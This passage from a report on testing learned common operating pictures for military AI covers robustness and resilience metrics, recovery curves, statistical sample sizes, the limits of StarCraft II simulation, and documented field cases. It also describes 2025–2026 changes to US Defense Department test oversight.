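The Naval Postgraduate School project proposes comparing different types of model, such as a neural network, a random forest and a Bayesian network. It assumes that an adversary can rarely find one input that fools several types, so frequent disagreement is a sign of manipulated data. The models reacted very differently to altered data, which supports the idea. The random forest's accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.7% at worst, though a perfect starting score often means that the testers reused the training data. The comparison would help less with a learned picture when the laydown is new, because models that all trained on enemies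 starting in corners may agree on the wrong corner.

### Robustness and recovery need different tests

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers in this field use the two words interchangeably, and they give each its own formula. In both, $u$ is a disturbance, such as noise in the observations:

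$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u \sim \rho_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The first test starts the episode normally and continues the disturbance throughout. The second starts the episode after the disturbance has ended, at time $t_u$, in a state $s_u$ that the disturbance produced. A policy can do well on one test and badly on the other. It may cope with steady noise but never have been trained from the unusual states that a shock leaves behind, or it may recover from almost any state but be unable to act precisely while the noise lasts.

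By these definitions, Sur and colleagues' GPS and sight-range tests measure robustness. Their laydown tests are closer to the second formula, because the agents start in an unfamiliar state and then operate under normal conditions. But a designer chose those starting states, whereas the states in $\rho_u$ result from a disruption.

The second formula also has a gap when the agents have memory. A jammed agent may have stored a wrong enemy position, which is part of the damage it has to recover from. If the tester starts a fresh episode in state $s_u$ and clears the agents' memory, the test leaves out that damage and overstates recovery.

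Li and colleagues ran more than 82,000 experiments on robot hands, quadrotors, traffic lights and power grids, with 13 types of disturbance. Policies that withstood noise in every agent's actions could still fail when a single agent received noisy observations. So good performance without GPS is weak evidence that a policy will withstand jammed messages. They also found that sharing one set of network weights among all agents, as Sur and colleagues do, can make a team less robust. It is unknown whether this applies to a learned picture, because Li and colleagues used different tasks and algorithms.

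### The resilience curve

A final score cannot show recovery. If a team wins 80% of episodes with its GPS jammed throughout, that result does not show how it would perform after the signal returned. To find out, a tester has to start and end the disruption during the episode and record performance at every step. Win rate cannot be used for this because an episode's outcome is known only at the end. The tester could instead record the friendly side's remaining health, or the share of enemies that the picture places within weapon range of their true positions.

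Engineers call the record a resilience curve. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) compares several ways to summarise one, including the resilience loss,

$$RL = \int_{t_f}^{t_h} \left[P_R(t) - P(t)\right] dt,$$

where $P(t)$ is actual performance, $P_R(t)$ is the performance expected without the disruption, $t_f$ is when the system starts to absorb the shock and $t_h$ is when recovery is complete. A simulator can supply $P_R(t)$ directly, by running the same episode with the same random seed and no disruption.

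The area needs other numbers next to it. Suppose two systems normally place 90% of enemies correctly, and jamming begins 60 steps before the end:

| System | Deepest loss | Steps to recover | Level regained | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 points | 20 | 90% | 6 |
| B | 10 points | Never | 80% | 6 |

System A loses most of its picture at once, then recovers at a steady rate. System B loses a little and stays at that level. The areas under their curves of picture quality over time are equal, and both teams might win equally often, but a commander about to cross open ground would much rather have B.

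*RESMETRIC* (2025), a software package for analyzing performance curves, marks four moments: when the dip starts, when performance falls below a chosen threshold, when it rises above the threshold again, and when it settles. The recovery time is meaningful to users because they can set the threshold at the level below which the picture is no longer worth consulting.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) defines recovery without a threshold. Degradation time runs from the disruption to the lowest reward, and restoration time runs from there to the highest reward that follows. The paper applies this definition to a learned controller for a simulated power grid, which was fed false measurements while the grid itself was left unchanged. In one dip, performance declined for about 190 steps (roughly 16 hours of grid time) and recovered over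 about 110 steps (roughly 9 hours). The definition is sensitive to chance because a lucky peak late in an episode lengthens the restoration time.

Their results also show how recovery measures can understate the damage when a system fails completely. The most damaging attacker, itself trained by reinforcement learning, cut the controller's survival time and total reward to below 30% of normal. Yet the area between the reward curves was smaller under this attacker (109 per 1,000 steps) than under moderately frequent random faults (146), and the attacker caused the fewest dips per 1,000 steps. This is probably because a blackout ends the episode, so the worst outcomes contribute few steps to the averages. A tester has to report how many episodes end before the system recovers and count them as failures.

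The household robot study has the same issue in a milder form. Its recovery cost is the extra planning, movement and risk that a robot needs to get back to acceptable progress after a disruption. Two of the ten methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed 56.3% and 55.8% of tasks, but their recovery costs were 57.3 and 11.9, a difference that a success rate can't show. The method with the lowest recovery cost, 6.5, completed only 38.5% of tasks. It may recover efficiently, or it may recover only from easy disruptions, so that hard ones never add to its recovery cost.

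A test should keep recording performance after the system has recovered. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025) studies an industrial robot that learns to sort objects from human demonstrations. After a disruption such as darkness ended, the robot's performance could decline again because it had forgotten some of what it had learned. The study therefore measures steadiness, meaning how often performance switches between acceptable and unacceptable, as well as the speed of recovery. A COP network could forget in this way if it keeps learning in the field, but not if its weights are frozen.

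The closest thing to a resilience curve for the COP method is a plot by Sur and colleagues. It shows the picture error over individual episodes, with a dot wherever a unit dies. They don't measure how long the error takes to fall after a death, but they could do so from their existing runs, without new training.

### Detection, diagnosis and the human operator

A performance curve doesn't show whether anyone noticed the problem. Detecting problems is a central concern of FAIREST, a framework for planning resilience tests of military systems that contain AI. Researchers at Virginia Tech developed it for the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a US university network. SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025) describes nine elements across three phases: planning, response, and teamwork between humans and AI. SERC's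 *Research Highlight* (2026) lists eight testable requirements: degradation detection, root cause attribution, response, evaluation, operator confidence, operator readiness, execution assurance, and retesting.

For a learned picture, the first two would mean measuring how many steps pass between the start of jamming and a warning, how often the system warns when nothing is wrong, and whether it names the right cause. None of the COP studies does this. An agent could easily raise an alarm when its GPS reads zero, but noticing that the enemy has started somewhere new would be much harder.

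The evidence for FAIREST is thin so far. In a simulated minefield with reduced visibility, agents with a strategy based on the framework hit fewer mines than agents with the degraded model. Almost any sensible response should beat no response, so this doesn't show that the framework leads to better tests than a competent engineer would design without it. The researchers also leave setting pass marks to future work. For now, FAIREST is useful as a list of questions that testers can't answer with a win rate.

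The operator's own performance also needs testing. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) proposes measuring how much of their task performance people keep when the AI helping them gets worse, separately from how good they were to begin with. People who work unaided serve as a check, since a fault in the AI should not affect them. A similar test could give officers a correct picture, a corrupted one or only the raw reports. If officers with the corrupted picture do worse than those with only the raw reports, the picture is harming their performance, however accurate it is on average.

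### How many scenarios and training runs?

On the three test laydowns of Withdrawing Attack, the COP method won 78%, 54% and 77% of 5,000 episodes each. The standard error of each win rate $w$ is $\sqrt{w(1-w)/5000}$, or about 0.006 to 0.007, so each rate is very precise for its own laydown. But a user will face some other laydown, and the standard deviation between the three rates is 0.136, much more than these standard errors.

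Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between scenarios, $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between episodes within a scenario, and $n$ the number of episodes in each. The variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar w) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Kn}.$$

Here the first term is about $0.136^2/3 = 0.0062$ and the second about $0.2/15{,}000 = 0.000013$. Running more episodes would shrink only the second term, which is already negligible. The standard error is the square root of the sum, 0.078. With only three scenarios, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, so the average win rate is 0.70 ± 0.34. The upper end exceeds 1, so the calculation is rough. It also treats the laydowns as a random sample of those a user might meet, but the researchers chose them by hand.

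Comparisons between methods have the same problem. On the eight test laydowns of the 2024 study, the COP method led raw shared observations by an average of 4 points, but its lead on individual laydowns ranged from −40 to +53 points. The 95% interval for the average lead is about −17 to +26.

Training runs add a third source of variation. If $R$ is the number of runs and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between them, and a good run is equally good on every laydown, then

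$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar w) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{KRn}.$$

The COP studies don't report $\sigma_r$ for test laydowns. With an assumed value of 0.08, the standard errors would be:

| Laydowns | Training runs | Episodes per laydown and run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 1 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 0.112 |
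| 300 | 1 | 50 | 15,000 | 0.080 |
| 30 | 5 | 100 | 15,000 | 0.044 |
| 300 | 5 | 10 | 15,000 | 0.037 |

Running ten times as many episodes on the same three laydowns does not reduce the standard error. Using thirty laydowns and five training runs cuts it by more than half with the original number of test episodes. The extra laydowns take little effort if a generator produces them. The extra training runs take a lot of compute, but without them the result applies only to one network, not to the method that produced it.

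### A reporting checklist

- The win rate on every held-out scenario and in training, with the scores of a simple rule and the best other method on the same scenarios.
- The whole severity curve for each type of degradation, and the lowest acceptable win rate, set in advance.
- The position error for enemies in view and out of view, in metres or pixels, next to the error from leaving each enemy at its last reported position.
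- The number of live enemies missing from the picture and of dead ones still on it.
- The coverage and size of the stated 95% regions, in training and in each test condition.
- For disruptions during an episode, the depth of loss, the time to recover, the level regained, the delay before any warning, and the share of episodes that never recover.
- The number of scenarios, who chose them and how, the number of training runs, and an interval that reflects both kinds of variation.

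## How much does a simulated test say about field use?

The two COP studies tested their systems only in StarCraft II. The game is simpler than a real operation in at least five ways, and most of these differences would make field results worse than the simulated ones.

### What the simulator leaves out

The simulated enemy follows fixed rules. Field results would be worse against a human opponent, who looks for weaknesses and keeps exploiting them. For example, if friendly units always rush to where the scout reports an enemy, an opponent who notices can put a decoy there.

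Sur and colleagues assume that the maximum number of units is known, and each unit has its own entries in the input. A force in the field doesn't know how many enemies there are, and a picture with room for six units can't show a seventh. The fixed entries also mean that the network doesn't have to work out whether two reports describe the same tank. The merged detection lists at the Ingolstadt intersection showed that this is hard, so field results would probably be worse here too.

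Terrain could make performance in the field better or worse than in simulation. The simulated agents observe no geographical features and have a circular field of view, whereas hills and buildings block real sensors. But a field system could use a digital map to work out where a hidden vehicle can't be, which the simulated agents can't do.

The simulator supplies the ground truth for training. Nobody has this for a real enemy, so a network could not keep correcting its picture this way during an operation, and its users could not measure the picture error. Exercises in which vehicles on both sides log their positions can provide some ground truth, but a friendly unit plays the enemy. The simulator also gives an agent the exact distance and health of any enemy it sees, while no real sensor measures a tank's health. The lack of ground truth and the less exact observations would both make field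 results worse.

Finally, no human operator takes part, and the effect of adding one is also unpredictable. Operators can catch errors. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues for narrow uses, where people still have a good idea of what the output should look like. They would have the least idea of what it should look like for enemies that nobody can see. Operators can also act on a wrong output. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how a US Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile during the Iraq war, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. The Patriot was not a learned system, and the inquiry found several other causes. Operators may also not use the tool. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*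 mentions a fighter pilot who switched off an AI assistant before it could help.

Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) provide a more general way to compare a game with a real command task in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force. They describe both using the same ten characteristics, including clutter, incomplete information, the clarity of the goal and the availability of data. Another is how quickly past tactics and learning become outdated. In their example, knowledge of the environment stays valid for at least two weeks but probably not more than a month. A score from the field would go out of date in this way, but a simulated score does not, because StarCraft's rules don't change during a study.

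### Why held-out scenarios share the simulator's errors

Let $M$ be the training scenario, $M'$ a held-out scenario in the same simulator and $M^*$ the real operation. The change in performance from training to the field is then

$$J(\pi; M^*) - J(\pi; M) = \left[J(\pi; M^*) - J(\pi; M')\right] + \left[J(\pi; M') - J(\pi; M)\right].$$

A held-out test measures only the second bracket. The first bracket contains every error that $M$ and $M'$ share, and adding more scenarios from the same simulator doesn't reduce it.

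For example, a simulated agent detects every live enemy within its sight range, but a real sensor might detect only 60% of them. The network has learned that an empty entry means no enemy is nearby, yet with this sensor, four in ten nearby enemies would also leave an empty entry. Testing on a thousand held-out laydowns would not reveal this problem, because they all use the simulator's detection rule.

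A second simulator helps if its errors differ from the first one's. Suppose each simulator's estimate of the field win rate has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two errors have correlation $\rho$. The difference between the estimates then has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With $\sigma = 20$ points and $\rho = 0.9$, this is about 9 points, so the estimates can be fairly close while both are 20 points off. SMAClite would be a convenient second simulator, but it reimplements the StarCraft benchmark and so probably shares most of that benchmark's errors.

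Recorded exercise data comes from real sensors, terrain and movement. A tester can feed the recorded observations to the network and compare its picture with the logged positions. This method works much less well for a policy, because the recorded enemy cannot react when the policy chooses an action that differs from the recorded one.

Live trials include the radios, the operators and an opponent who reacts, but they are few. If a system succeeds in all of 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 trials without a failure. A dangerous condition that comes up in one mission out of 100 has only an 18% chance of appearing in 20 ordinary trials.

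### Documented cases outside simulation

The best-known case is an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, from December 2021, reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program performed well with one sensor, which viewed a lone surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data, although its confidence was 90%, and he blamed the training data.

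The case is a good illustration but weak evidence. It rests on one general's spoken remarks, and Defense One gives no sample size, no description of the model and no exact score for the original sensor. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear which of them caused the failure. Later accounts don't add independent support. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) summarised the Defense One article. A 2026 article in Military Times also cites it, but describes the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", although Simpson described a change of sensor data, not an operation.

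A more recent case is DASH-2, a 2025 Air Force exercise in which human staff and AI tools both planned strikes on a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI plans would have worked. The speed matters less if someone has to check the plans. At five minutes each, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff took to write theirs.

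The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a *Los Angeles Times* investigation of a 2026 strike on a school, which US investigators thought American forces had probably carried out. The investigation points to failings in old target databases, including a missed note that the site was a school. The case shows that the information a system starts from can be badly wrong, whereas the simulator always provides the exact initial state. It isn't evidence that a learned model failed to generalise.

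### What US test rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, which checks whether they work in realistic use. It requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the development data, includes out-of-distribution samples and stays hidden from the developers. This resembles the sequestered tests described earlier. Under the manual, testers should also consider that repeated training on the same data can produce different models, and evaluate whether users notice and respond to unexpected behaviour. Simulation is meant to complement live data and must itself be validated.

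However, the manual explicitly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. A policy like the one in the COP studies, trained by reinforcement learning, therefore falls outside it. The picture decoder on its own is closer to the supervised learning that the manual focuses on, because it trains on known right answers. The exclusion apparently still stood in July 2026, when the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* listed the manual without any recorded change. (The Department of War is the Department of Defense under its new name.)

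The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), also has much less capacity than it used to. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut in its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing had risen back to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some of those removed had finished testing or been cancelled.

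Hegseth's order called some of the office's functions redundant and projected savings of $300 million a year. But in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, staff said they had more programmes than before, some outside their expertise. They pointed in particular to gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which is needed to judge a test with jammed GPS or radio. The auditors found a higher risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but no confirmed cases.

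Outsiders can also see less of the results. The office removed all its public reports from its website, which led two members of Congress to object, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). A separate office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

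The policy behind these changes puts speed first. In January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The requirement for a hidden test dataset comes from a manual, so the board could presumably waive it. The strategy also funds faster development of simulations and calls for measuring success by continuous field experiments, with feedback from operators "within days not years".

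### The Army experiments of 2026

In July 2026, the US Army tried out COA-GPT, a generative planning tool, at a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The tool comes from the Army Research Laboratory, which also took part in the COP studies. DVIDS, the military's media service, reports that the tool could cut planning from days or hours to seconds and that soldiers' feedback shapes its development. The report includes no scores, comparison with human planners or held-out conditions. The test manual also doesn't cover the tool, because it is generative AI.

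The Army has also tried its aided target recognition, which helps soldiers find targets in drone imagery, with an operational unit. According to ExecutiveGov, the training images come from a range of environments and include hidden and camouflaged targets, which is a sensible response to the kind of failure Simpson described. But this account also cites only soldier feedback, and a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona was still to come. ExecutiveGov doesn't report how often the system finds targets or whether the unit used it anywhere unlike the training environments, though the Army may have unpublished results.

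Soldier feedback shows how people use the tool, which the StarCraft tests leave out. However, it is a poor way to measure accuracy, because a soldier who goes to a marked position can report that no tank is there but may never learn about a tank that the system missed.

### Is simulation necessary, or misleading?

Supporters of simulation argue that it is the only affordable way to test rare conditions. The number of trials needed supports this for policies, since nobody can stage hundreds of live battles with jammed radios and an enemy who fights back. Simulated tests have also found weaknesses, such as the sharp drop in performance in Air-Ground Recon when the agents lost GPS. The Pentagon's manual relies on simulation for infrequent and dangerous conditions, and GAO has recommended more frequent testing with digital twins, which are simulations of a particular real system.

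For perception, however, "only" is too strong. The Air Force found its target-recognition failure by running the program on data from a different sensor, a test that requires neither a simulator nor combat. A developer of a learned operating picture could run a similar test on recordings from an exercise site left out of training.

Critics reply that simulation gives unearned confidence, and researchers do sometimes claim more than their tests support, as Sur and colleagues did about disrupted communications. The Air Force case doesn't show that simulation misleads, though, because the overconfidence there came from the model and its training data. No published study seems to compare a learned common operating picture's scores in simulation with its results in the field, so how far they differ is unknown.

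Because most of the simplifications make the task easier, a bad simulated result should count for more than a good one. A policy that fails against a scripted enemy with perfect sensors will probably fail against a real one, unless the failure comes from a quirk of the simulator. Success under those conditions only justifies testing the policy under harder ones.

Testers could also check the simulator by writing down its predictions before a live trial. In Air-Ground Recon, the simulator predicts that losing GPS lowers the win rate by 29 points. With 20 live trials in each condition, the measured drop would have a 95% margin of error of about ±22 points, so the trials could reveal only large errors in the simulator.
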